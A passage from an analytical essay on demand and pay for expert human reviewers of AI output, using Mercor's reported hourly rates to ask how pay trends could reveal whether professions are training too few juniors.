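Foody says developers want three to four times as much expert work as Mercor can supply, but demand has grown so fast that this would probably be true even if every profession had kept training as many juniors as before. Mercor's stated average pay rose from $95 an hour in October 2025 to $111 in 2026. Rising pay alone would not show that professions are training fewer juniors, and this increase could mean that Mercor now hires more doctors and fewer writers.

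Comparing similar work in different fields would be more informative. Suppose pay for finding errors in contracts rises 30 percent over three years, while pay for finding errors in company accounts rises 20 percent. If law firms had cut their intake, accountancy firms had not, and developers' demand had grown equally in both fields, the extra 10 percentage points might reflect scarcity.

Comparing pay across experience levels could give a warning even sooner. If firms hired few juniors in 2024, people with five years' experience will be scarce in 2029, well before seniors are. Developers would then have to pay more for mid-career experts relative to both beginners and veterans.

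Falling pay would be harder to interpret, because it could mean that there are plenty of good reviewers, that models have learned to do the checking, or that developers have stopped paying for careful checks. Platforms could help distinguish these explanations by giving applicants the same error-finding test each year and publishing pass rates by profession and the year people started work. If lawyers who started in 2024 did worse after five years than those who started in 2018 had done at the same stage, low pay would be no reason to think that the profession had enough competent reviewers.
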